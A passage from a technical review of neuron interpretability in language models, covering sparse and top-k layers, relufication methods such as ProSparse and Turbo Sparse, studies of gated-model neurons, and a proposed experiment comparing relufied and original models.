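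The figure of 150 is not a count of unrelated concepts, though, because several sparse neurons may respond to variants of the same pattern, and a dense neuron that combined them would still have one meaning. The matching also relies on which neurons are active at the same time. If two sparse neurons usually fire together, they will appear to share dense neurons even if only one of them is related to those dense neurons. This probably contributes to the paper's finding that sparse neurons that often fire together map to similar sets of dense neurons.

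In a separate test, the researchers compared a dense neuron's weights with an average of the sparse neurons' weight vectors, weighted by their shares in that dense neuron. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling, so the dense neurons do seem to combine the sparse ones to a considerable degree.

The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer into a narrower dense one produces polysemantic neurons. Engineers who sparsify a dense model start from the dense layer instead, and usually don't widen it. If a neuron already combines 150 patterns, making it fire less often will not separate them unless further training also changes its weights.

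### Using the sparse layer to test SAEs

The same layer can be used to test methods that look for features without using the layer's neurons, because its output is by design a sum of eight known vectors. The team trained an SAE with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465. A transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

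The SAE's solution was worse than the one the neurons provide. The neurons' own vectors would allow a perfect reconstruction with eight active features, while the SAE's reconstruction had an error of about 4%. This is an argument for building models with understandable neurons, since an SAE trained afterwards may miss the units that the model uses.

### Top-k on the output of each layer

Takahashi and colleagues had a similar motive. If an SAE has no feature for some concept, it is hard to know whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it. They wanted a model whose internal state would already look like SAE features.

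The models use the Llama design with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a running state of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, and were trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Each layer except the last two keeps only the 64 largest numbers of its output (6.3% or 3.1% of them). This limit was introduced gradually over the first fifth of training because that helped the models learn.

The paper calls these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the running state, not hidden units of an MLP layer. The results therefore don't show whether top-k makes MLP neurons easier to interpret, though they do show how the same rule behaves in larger models with more varied text.

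The ordinary model is also an easier baseline to beat here, because there is little reason for a single coordinate of its running state to represent a single concept. Its layers read that state through weight matrices, so one could rotate the coordinate axes and adjust the matrices to match without changing any prediction. A top-k rule compares coordinates with one another, so the choice of axes matters.

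### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each coordinate's activity was spread over the vocabulary. If m_d is its average activation on vocabulary token d, its token entropy is

H = −Σ p_d log p_d, with p_d = m_d / Σ m

The entropy is 0 if the coordinate responds to only one token. If it responds equally to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the entropy is log 32,000, or about 10.4.

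In the early layers of the 24-layer dense model, average token entropy was 9.3 to 9.5. It dropped in the middle layers and rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the top-k models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, which do not use the top-k rule, where it rose sharply. An entropy of 9.4 corresponds to responding equally to about 12,000 tokens, and an entropy of 6.5 corresponds to responding equally to fewer than 700.

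Much of this drop could come simply from setting weak activations to zero. Suppose a coordinate has an average activation of 10 on ten tokens and 0.1 on 10,000 others. Its token entropy is 8.9. Setting the weak activations to zero lowers it to 2.3, although the coordinate still responds most strongly to the same ten tokens. The formula also requires non-negative averages, but the coordinates of an ordinary model take both signs, and the paper does not explain how it handled negative averages.

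A low token entropy also doesn't guarantee that a unit is interesting. Heap and colleagues found that SAE features of random networks also tended to concentrate on a few tokens. A unit that responds to a broad idea, such as work, has a higher entropy than one that responds only to commas.

A second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to capture whether the tokens with high average activation on a coordinate have related meanings. It is the entropy of the cosine similarities between the embeddings of each pair of these tokens, sorted into 1,000 bins. The dense model scored 4.3 to 4.4, and the top-k models scored 3.0 to 3.7.

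The basic flaw in this measure is that it depends on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are. If a coordinate responds to many tokens that are all equally unrelated, every pair falls into the same bin and the entropy is 0, just as it would be for a set of close synonyms. A coordinate with only two preferred tokens has one pair to compare, so it also scores very low. The drop in semantic entropy is therefore weak evidence that the coordinates represent coherent concepts.

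### Steering with a single coordinate

The steering experiments are more convincing because they test what a coordinate does. Takahashi and colleagues picked coordinates with low semantic entropy and labeled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most. They then added a constant to one coordinate at every position while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time".

Raising the "science" coordinate produced a story about scientists trying to understand a changing world. Raising the "number" coordinate produced little except number words, and raising the "work" coordinate produced a muddled passage about a power plant and its engines. The interventions clearly changed the topic, but they often made the text less coherent.

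A random direction would probably not have had such recognizable effects. When Paulo and colleagues intervened on the features of an SAE with random weights, the changes in the model's output were not interpretable, even in late layers. But Takahashi and colleagues show only a few selected coordinates, so it is unclear how many would have effects this recognizable. They also did not try the same interventions on their dense models.

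The fixed axes also let the researchers follow one coordinate through training. In the first 1,000 steps, the "work" coordinate responded selectively to that word only in the lower layers. By the end of training, it did so in nearly all layers. Such tracking is difficult with SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint, because their features may not match.

### What the top-k rule cost

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the rule "does not materially degrade language-model performance". Their own results for the largest model, with 24 layers and a state of 2,048 numbers, contradict this:

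| Measure | Dense | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 29.5% | 21.4% |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| WinoGrande accuracy | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| OpenBookQA accuracy | 25.4% | 27.8% |

ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, usually offers four answers, so guessing gives about 25%. The top-k model beat guessing by less than half as much as the dense model did. Its scores on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA dropped little, but the dense model was already close to guessing on those, so there was little room for a drop. An eight-layer dense model of the same width had a perplexity of 11.22, slightly better than that of the 24-layer top-k model.

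Increasing k, the number of entries kept in the running state, recovered only part of the lost performance. In an eight-layer model with a state of 1,024 numbers, perplexity was 18.75 at k = 8 and 16.13 at k = 64. Even with half the numbers kept (k = 512), it was 15.81, noticeably worse than the dense model's 14.67. Restricting the state may do so much harm because every later layer depends on it.

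In a Japanese paper, also titled *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) made up for the loss by making the top-k model wider. They compared a top-k model with a state of 3,072 numbers to a dense one with 1,024. At 24 layers, the top-k model predicted text better, with a perplexity of about 9.5 compared with 11.8. But its accuracy was lower on ARC-Easy (47% compared with 57%) and on average over six benchmarks (36.4% compared with 37.7%).

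## ReLU and relufied language models

Korznikov and colleagues made their layers sparse before training began. Pretraining is expensive, so people who want a faster model more often start with a gated model that is already trained. Relufication is a common way to make such a model sparse. An answer would be most useful in practice for these relufied models, but there is also the least direct evidence about them.

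### How relufication works

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, used a simple procedure:

1. Replace GELU or SiLU with ReLU in every MLP layer. In a gated layer, this changes only the gate.
2. Continue training on ordinary text until the model recovers. They used 30 billion tokens, about 3% of what Llama 7B had originally seen.

A second stage of relufication adds ReLUs after the normalization layers. This makes the inputs to the attention and MLP layers sparse, but the zeros are in coordinates of the normalized residual stream, not in neurons.

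The swap produced 94% sparsity in Falcon 7B, which has plain GELU layers, but only 62% in Llama 7B, which has gated ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues traced the difference to Llama's gate values, many of which are above zero and so pass through ReLU unchanged. They proposed ReLU(z − 1), which outputs zero unless the gate value exceeds 1, and expected it to remove about 95% of Llama's activations. However, *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports only 71% sparsity in a Llama model with a shifted ReLU, and *ProSparse* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) also reports failing to replicate the higher figure.

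ProSparse adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ|aᵢ|

The sum runs over the activations of all neurons. This L1 penalty pushes small activations toward zero as strongly as large ones, so a small activation stays nonzero only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. The factor λ starts low and rises in stages, which gives the model time to adapt. With a constant λ, the model was about as sparse but averaged 36.3 on the benchmarks instead of 38.5. A final step raises the cutoff slightly above zero, which added about one percentage point of sparsity.

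Turbo Sparse puts a ReLU on both readings of a gated neuron:

aᵢ = max(0, gᵢ · x) × max(0, uᵢ · x)

A neuron is then active only when both readings are positive, and its activation is never negative. The team reached 90% sparsity in Mistral 7B without a penalty, but used 150 billion tokens of further training.

The most recent version comes from *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026). It replaces SiLU with a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and is identical to SiLU for positive ones. It also applies an L1 penalty to the gate's output. At each training step, the penalty's weight λ rises by 3% if the model is less sparse than the target and falls by about as much if it is sparser. An engineer can therefore choose the sparsity level in advance.

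| Method and model | Penalty | Further training | Sparsity | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, Falcon 7B | none | 30 billion tokens | 94% | accuracy 66.8%, 65.2% |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, Llama 7B | none | 30 billion | 62% | accuracy 68.4%, 67.1% |
| ProSparse, Llama 2 7B | rising | 89 billion | 89% | accuracy 38.0%, 38.5% |
| Turbo Sparse, Mistral 7B | none | 150 billion | 90% | accuracy 61.6%, 63.7% |
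| Model casting, 0.8B model | adaptive | about 80 billion | 89% | loss 2.145, 2.160 |

The accuracy figures come from different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only within a row. The small improvements in the third and fourth rows probably have little to do with ReLU. Both teams trained on instruction data as well as ordinary text, and Mistral's largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training on math word problems.

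The last row is the most informative about quality because its "before" figure comes from a control, a copy of the same model that Lomeli and colleagues gave the same further training but with SiLU. The sparse model's loss was 0.7% higher than the control's. A plain ReLU swap raised the loss about as much but reached only 76% sparsity.

Some newer methods change more than the activation function. In *Continual LLM Upcycling* (2026), a small added network predicts which neurons to use for each token, and its output replaces the sigmoid part of the SwiGLU gate. Whether a neuron turns on then depends on weights that the original model did not have, so there is less reason to expect the neuron to keep its old role.

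### What the swap does to one neuron

Right after ReLU replaces SiLU, a neuron keeps its two input vectors and its output vector. If its gate reading is 2 and its second reading is 3, its activation changes only from 5.3 to 6. If the gate reading is negative, the activation becomes zero. This removes an activation at most about 0.28 times the size of the second reading, because SiLU never goes below about −0.28.

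The swap therefore acts much like a cutoff, but it removes activations based on the sign of the gate instead of their size. The strongest activations usually remain, on nearly the same tokens, so a list of the neuron's top examples would hardly change. A detection test that samples weak activations might give a higher score even though the neuron has learned nothing new.

Relufication can remove the part of a neuron's behavior that made sense. In the OLMo neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the activity that matched its output vector, "again", occurred when the gate and the second reading were both negative. A ReLU on the gate would delete all of that activity. It would keep the activity before words like "meanwhile" and "instead", when the gate is positive and the second reading is negative. A ReLU on both readings would delete that too, leaving only the activity when both are positive,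 in which Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern. This is a single neuron, and further training might move the lost function elsewhere.

### How far neurons move during further training

If the weights barely change after the swap to ReLU, the neurons probably keep their old concepts, including any unrelated ones that share a neuron. Two findings suggest that the weights do change little. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the distribution of readings entering the activation function hardly changed during fine-tuning, so they could predict the final sparsity. Turbo Sparse compared the first layer of Llama 2 7B with that of a relufied version and found no change in the distribution of the second reading. The ProSparse results fit less well. Sparsity rose during training only with a penalty, but ProSparse could not reproduce the flat trend that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for the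 shifted ReLU.

Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that relufication "barely changes the weights". They relufied three small vision networks, fine-tuning each for one epoch. The share of negative readings went from 63% to 70% in one network, from 58.3% to 57.7% in another and from 71% to 74% in the third. They infer from this that the original GELU outputs were already close to zero where ReLU later made them exactly zero.

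None of this directly measures how much individual neurons changed. A distribution over a whole layer would look the same if two neurons swapped roles, or if every neuron began responding to different text but at the same rate as before. A better test would compare each neuron's vectors before and after relufication, and correlate its activations on the same text. Nobody appears to have published such measurements for a relufied language model. The limited fine-tuning in the earlier work makes large changes unlikely, but that is also an inference.

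Methods that add a penalty must change the neurons more than the swap to ReLU alone. In Lomeli and colleagues' 0.8-billion-parameter model, 31% of activations were non-zero after the swap without a penalty, and 11% with one. Both runs started from the same model and lasted equally long, so the penalty removed about two thirds of the activations that would have remained without it. If these were mostly weak activations, as they may have been, the neurons' main patterns survived. But training could also have moved some of a neuron's concepts to other neurons, which interpretability researchers would hope for.

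That experiment also used more training tokens after the swap than before it, in a ratio of five to four, so the model was sparse for about half its training rather than for a brief repair phase. The team also converted Qwen3-1.7B, an existing model from Alibaba, to about 90% sparsity. Comparing neurons in the two models could show whether they change roles more when training after the swap is longer.

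### Neurons in a family of ReLU models

Models trained with ReLU from the start show how neurons can develop when activations include exact zeros throughout training. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and plain ReLU layers. They recorded only whether each neuron was on or off, which is easy because an inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero.

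Many neurons in the first half of each model stayed inactive throughout more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These dead neurons made up over 70% of some layers in the largest model. The second half of each model had none. The researchers suggest that early layers have more neurons than they need because they deal with a limited number of simple patterns, such as particular words, whereas later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons.

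Some of the live neurons in the early layers were token detectors. A neuron counted as one if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Token detectors are about as monosemantic as a neuron can be, but the largest model had only 5,351 of them, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Larger models had more of them, and there were similar detectors for two- and three-token phrases.

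The output vectors of token detectors were also easy to interpret. A neuron that fires on "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it, and suppresses "weather" itself. In over 80% of detectors, the output vector pointed away from the tokens that triggered the neuron. Voita and colleagues think this helps the model erase the current word as it prepares to predict the next.

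Other neurons responded almost entirely to a token's position in the text rather than its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position. These neurons have a clear role, but an automated explainer given only text snippets would probably miss it and give them a low score.

The study had no GELU or gated control, so it can't establish that ReLU produced the token detectors. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the Pythia models, which use GELU. By contrast, many neurons in the early layers of these models each fired on many unrelated phrases, and the models seemed to represent compound words such as "social security" through combinations of these neurons. Neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, were mostly in the middle layers.

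This contrast is suggestive, but the two studies used different data and methods, and the largest OPT model is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that their probes had selected, while Voita and colleagues counted the neurons that passed a test. A model could easily have thousands of token detectors among many more polysemantic neurons. Pythia's layers, unlike Llama's, are not gated, so the contrast is weak evidence about Llama.

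Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half the neurons in the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model were still unused after 150 tokens. With 97% of activations at zero, random firing at the average rate would leave only about 1% unused. The difference could mean that neurons follow the topic of a text, so the same ones keep firing while the topic lasts. It could also arise without topic-following neurons, because the random baseline assumes that all neurons in a layer fire equally often. Dead neurons would never be used, and rarely active ones could easily go unused for 150 tokens. A fairer baseline would keep each neuron's firing rate and shuffle the order of the tokens across texts.

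Squared-ReLU models offer less evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that the sparsity of Nemotron-H 8B was steady, staying at or above 91.8% in all 256 batches of text, but they measured how many neurons fire, not what the neurons respond to.

### Comparisons with other activation functions

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained models the size of GPT-2 small with different activation functions in their plain MLP layers, then counted how many components (neurons and single attention channels) supplied 90% of the net push toward each predicted token. The median was 53 with GELU and 32 with ReLU.

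Sparsity may not explain the ReLU model's result, because softplus did almost as well, with 36 components. Softplus is a smooth function, log(1 + eᶻ), that never outputs zero. When Oskin traced the inputs of these components back through the model, the softplus model needed fewer components in total than the ReLU model (123 and 182, compared with 736 for GELU). So exact zeros were not necessary for a small circuit. The ReLU and softplus models also had a modified attention layer that the GELU model lacked, which may account for part of their advantage.

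Oskin also measured readability by comparing the tokens that a neuron's input weights point to with the tokens that activate it. ReLU scored highest, but the ReLU models were less accurate on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. They got 21–22% right, compared with 25–27% for the GELU models that trained successfully. The three GELU models that trained badly also scored higher on readability than the successful ones. A model can become easier to read because it has learned less, which may partly explain ReLU's score.

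On a different measure, ReLU had no advantage. Oskin described each component by the tokens associated with its inputs and checked whether the description contained a token on which the component fired. Among components that clearly promoted the predicted token, the descriptions succeeded 4.6 times as often as random ones with GELU and 3.0 times as often with ReLU. For the other components, the figures were 2.9 with GELU and 2.7 with ReLU.

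Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, included gated networks but trained them on artificial data instead of text. The inputs fell into 25 clusters, each with its own rule for computing the answer. Each network had one layer of 4,096 neurons. They called a neuron specialized if its input weights pointed almost entirely along the directions relevant to one cluster. In a gated network, both of a neuron's input weight vectors had to meet this criterion. They measured how much of a specialized neuron's squared activation came from inputs in its own cluster.

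| Network | Neurons that matter to the output | Specialized | Specialized neurons with over half their activity on one cluster | Share of neurons that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | about 10% |
| Plain, GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | about 36% |
| Gated, ReLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | about 42% |
| Gated, SiLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | about 41% |

The two gated rows come closest to the comparison needed to assess relufication. With ReLU, the specialized neurons were much more selective, but there were proportionally fewer of them. These effects roughly cancel, so the product of the two percentages, shown in the last column, is almost the same for both rows.

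Weak activations could also explain much of the difference in selectivity. Suppose a SiLU neuron's squared activation on each of the other 24 clusters is 2% of its squared activation on its own cluster. Its own cluster then supplies only 68% of the total, close to the 67% average that Abedsoltan and colleagues measured for the gated SiLU network. Setting the weak activations to zero would raise that share to 100% without changing any weights. The researchers did not test this. They also trained each network from scratch, so the results don't show what happens to a SiLU network that switches to ReLU late in training.

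### The missing head-to-head comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how interpretable neurons are in a relufied language model and in its gated original. Work on relufication focuses on accuracy, sparsity and speed, and the studies of ReLU neurons above have no gated language model as a control. Any claim that relufication does or does not make neurons easier to interpret is therefore a guess.

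A rough version of the comparison would be fairly cheap. The ProSparse team has released sparse versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, whose originals are also available, and the Turbo Sparse team did the same for Mistral 7B. But any difference could come from the extra training data instead of ReLU, and the fact that the sparse neurons fire less often would inflate some scores. A proper experiment needs four models:

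1. the original gated model
2. a copy that continues training with SiLU
3. a relufied copy that trains on the same tokens in the same order
4. the original with its weak activations set to zero and no further training

Lomeli and colleagues have already trained models that could serve as the first three, and the fourth requires no training. Applying the same cutoff to the second model would also help, because the result would differ from the relufied model only in whether it was trained with zeros.

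All four models start from the same weights, so neuron 500 in layer 10 can be compared across them. The analyst would draw several hundred neurons at random from the original model before seeing any scores, and keep counting any that later die. The analyst should also check that neuron 500 is still more similar to the original neuron 500 than to other neurons, both in its weight vectors and in its activations on the same text. If it isn't, only averages over neurons can be meaningfully compared.

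The analyst would compare explanation scores neuron by neuron at matched firing rates. If a relufied neuron fires on 8% of tokens, the analyst would set cutoffs for its counterparts in the SiLU models so that they also fire on 8%.

Each neuron should get a new description in every model, but the analyst should also test the original description on the relufied neuron. If the original works as well as the new one, the neuron still represents the same concept. If only the new one works, the neuron's role has changed, even if its score has not.

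Single scores are noisy, so the analyst should average the difference between models over many neurons. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, averaging over 500 neurons would give the mean difference to within about 0.013. That would be precise enough to easily detect a gap as large as the 0.20 in the top-k experiment.

Gurnee and colleagues used probes to test how well single neurons detect over 100 properties, such as language, part of speech and programming language. Researchers could use the same probes to track one neuron across the four models and to find the best detector of each property in each model. If a property's best neuron changes but the F1 score stays the same, relufication has moved the property to a different neuron without producing a better detector of it.

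Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians may find a neuron for people in general if its negative examples are all random tokens, or a neuron for anything political if they are all names of people who are not politicians. Either mistake could hide a change in how specific a neuron is.

The analyst would ablate (turn off) each neuron on tokens where it is active in all four models, and check whether its description predicts which next tokens become less likely. Turning off other active neurons with activations of similar size would provide a baseline. Without one, each neuron in the relufied model might appear more important because fewer neurons contribute to the output.

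The adaptive penalty allows training at several sparsity levels, for example 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. At the higher levels, the thresholded SiLU model will be a weak baseline. Turbo Sparse reports that keeping only the strongest 10% of activations in a small SwiGLU model raised perplexity from 28 to 112. At such levels, the analyst could run the SiLU models normally and apply the cutoff only when scoring. This would compare what the neurons respond to, but the descriptions would no longer cover everything the SiLU neurons contribute.

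### What each result would mean

If the relufied neurons scored higher than the original ones, but the thresholded neurons scored as high as the relufied ones, the gain would come from removing weak activations. An engineer could then get the same gain without further training, at least at sparsity levels that don't degrade the model too much. Relufication would matter for speed but not for interpretability.

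If the relufied neurons were still easier to interpret at equal firing rates, comparing them with the SiLU copy would help identify the cause. If the copy improved similarly, the likely cause would be the extra training or its data. If it did not, training with zeros would have made the neurons more coherent. Their old descriptions would then show whether they had kept their main concept and dropped unrelated ones, or had taken on new roles.

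Relufied neurons could also score lower than thresholded ones. This could happen because a model with fewer active neurons packs more information into each one, or because ReLU removes meaningful activity on the negative side of the gate, as it would in the "again" neuron. In that case, thresholding the original model would be better for someone who mainly wants to inspect neurons, even if the model ran more slowly.

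The scores might improve only above a certain sparsity level. A gain at 95% sparsity but not at 80% would fit the strong result from the much sparser top-k model, and would mean that most models relufied for speed are not sparse enough to benefit. If descriptions improved but ablation results did not, sparsity would have made it easier to tell when the neurons fire, but not what they do.

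## How interpretable the neurons of ordinary gated models are

Relufication can make neurons much easier to interpret only if the original neurons are hard to interpret, and until recently they seemed to be. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) found random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet significantly less interpretable than SAE features.

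The 1.7% figure comes from GPT-2 XL, which has plain GELU layers rather than gated ones. Several 2026 studies of gated models reached much more favorable conclusions about interpretability, though each used its own definition of an interpretable neuron.

### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues tested the belief that a circuit made of neurons has to be much larger than one made of SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which needs "has". For each neuron, they calculated

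score = (difference in activation between the two sentences) × (effect of that activation on the choice of verb)

They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb on 40 new pairs.

Earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, whereas their method used the activations of its hidden units. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, and no such function acts on the output coordinates. Neurons had therefore looked bad in earlier circuit research partly because researchers were testing output coordinates instead of neurons.

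The other change was in how they estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations (ten in this study), which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP instead. It holds the attention weights, the normalization factors and the sigmoid part of SiLU at their values for the current sentence, so that a single gradient calculation is enough. With the sigmoid part fixed at s, a gated neuron becomes

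a = s × (g · x) × (u · x)

Doubling x makes a four times as large, so multiplying x by the gradient of a gives 2a instead of a. Without a correction, every gated layer would double the credit passing through it, so RelP halves the gradient there. The simplified model is used only to choose the neurons, and the tests ran on the original model.

With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but with RelP they were about the same size. Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did about as well as SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

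The task makes small circuits easier to find because the test sentences follow fixed templates. The switched-off neurons stay at their average activations, which probably still encode that a verb comes next, so the circuit has to determine only whether that verb is singular or plural.

A circuit can be small even if nobody understands its neurons, so Arora and colleagues read the examples that most strongly activated some of the neurons in one agreement circuit. One neuron fired on plural nouns in several languages, and another had activations of opposite sign before different forms of the verb "be". The automatic descriptions were often worse than these readings. For example, the description of the plural-noun neuron's positive activations began "words indicating qualities or categories". A neuron that follows a pattern can therefore get a low explanation score because the explainer missed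 the pattern.

They also traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some neurons in a gated model have clear roles, but it doesn't show how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose the 23 for their meaningful descriptions.

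### Counting poles instead of neurons

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a gated model from Alibaba, have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each gated neuron counts as two. There is a good mathematical reason for counting this way. When the gate reading is large, SiLU hardly changes it, and the activation is close to the product of the neuron's two readings. That product equals

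(g · x)(u · x) = ¼ [((g + u) · x)² − ((g − u) · x)²]

The activation is therefore strongly positive when the input points along g + u, and strongly negative when it points along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that these two directions are roughly perpendicular in practice. Positive and negative activations occur on different inputs and push the model's output in opposite directions, so one description will rarely fit both.

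Counting poles separately still gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main function, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would meet that standard in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would have a different function at each pole, so they would not be monosemantic in the strict sense of responding to one concept.

"One main job" is also a fairly loose standard, because it allows small related offshoots. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of what looks like polysemanticity. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well count two jobs where someone who knew its history would see one that had grown.

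In a note, Cammarata warns that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes, on the neuron's depth, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Activations that seemed unrelated to the ship often turned out to predict the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it examined only earlier text. When only strong activations were considered, about 97% of the neurons in some small samples were free of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata included a figure mainly because early readers wanted one, and advises against treating it as precise.

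The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much models improved, because the testing methods also changed. The newer model is much larger and has gated layers, but the tools are also better, the unit is half a neuron instead of a whole one, and the standard for passing is different. Auditing GPT-2 XL in the same way would show how much of the rise comes from the model.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

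Most explanation methods describe the text on which a neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what the neuron adds to the running state. In their example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Apart from the name, the two subjects have nothing obvious in common. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name.

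They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept the same meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

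The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it counts only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. A neuron could contribute one concept in legal text and another in computer code without contributing both at once. The measure also ignores differences between inputs that lead to the same output. Someone who sees that the "John" neuron is active learns that the model is more likely to write "John", but not whether the conversation is about passwords or the Bible. That may be enough to explain an answer, but it isn't enough to monitor what a model is reading about.

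Like the "again" neuron, the "John" neuron could lose its function through relufication. Its activation is negative when its gate is open, so its second reading must be negative, and the double ReLU in Turbo Sparse would set both that reading and the activation to zero.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons are useful in practice, using models that were not sparse. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

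### Strong activations and the rest

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the best independent evidence on how much these results depend on strong activations. They compared the poles of gated neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B, testing how well the passages that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate another. On the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activations, scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features.

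This may explain why the neurons that Paulo and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 9B scored so poorly on detection. Their test samples all activation strengths equally, so most of its examples were not among a neuron's strongest. Differences between the models and tests could also account for the low scores. Still, the explanation suggests that the older, lower scores and the newer claims can both be correct, since the scores describe a neuron's whole range and the claims describe its strongest activations.

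Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that single neurons represented two-word phrases poorly, even when they scored very well on the usual probing measure. For each of 1,500 phrases, they looked for the best neuron. These neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a neuron is more active on a text with the phrase than on one without it. But the passage that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top passage contained it in 75.6% of cases. The neurons were evidently responding to something broader that happened to separate the test examples.

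The researchers describe a similar case with the Russian word for "red". Gemma 3 4B has no neuron dedicated to this color in the layer they studied, and instead activates three polysemantic ones. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons to represent "red" more cleanly. The superposition hypothesis predicts cases like this, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary and are unsure whether the model itself uses these combined features.

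*Understanding AI from the Inside* still holds the older view that neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem, to a person, unrelated. Its example of an easily interpreted neuron is one that is strongly positive on the word "blue", close to zero otherwise, and able to shift the output toward or away from blue-related concepts. A neuron that also activates weakly on related topics would fail the second condition, although Cammarata might well count it as having one main function.

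### Dependence on the text

Any such estimate also depends on the text researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to Goodfire's work. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so explanations should hold on unusual inputs as well as familiar ones. The post suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behavior, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

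The post gives no example of a neuron whose description fails on such text, so it identifies a missing test rather than an error. Still, the concern is reasonable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have one role or one dominant role, but they also mention a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "tornado" role. If a second role accounts for one activation in 1,000, a sample of 50 activations will miss it about 95% of the time. Missing it would hardly affect an average score, but it could matter a great deal if the rare role were dangerous.

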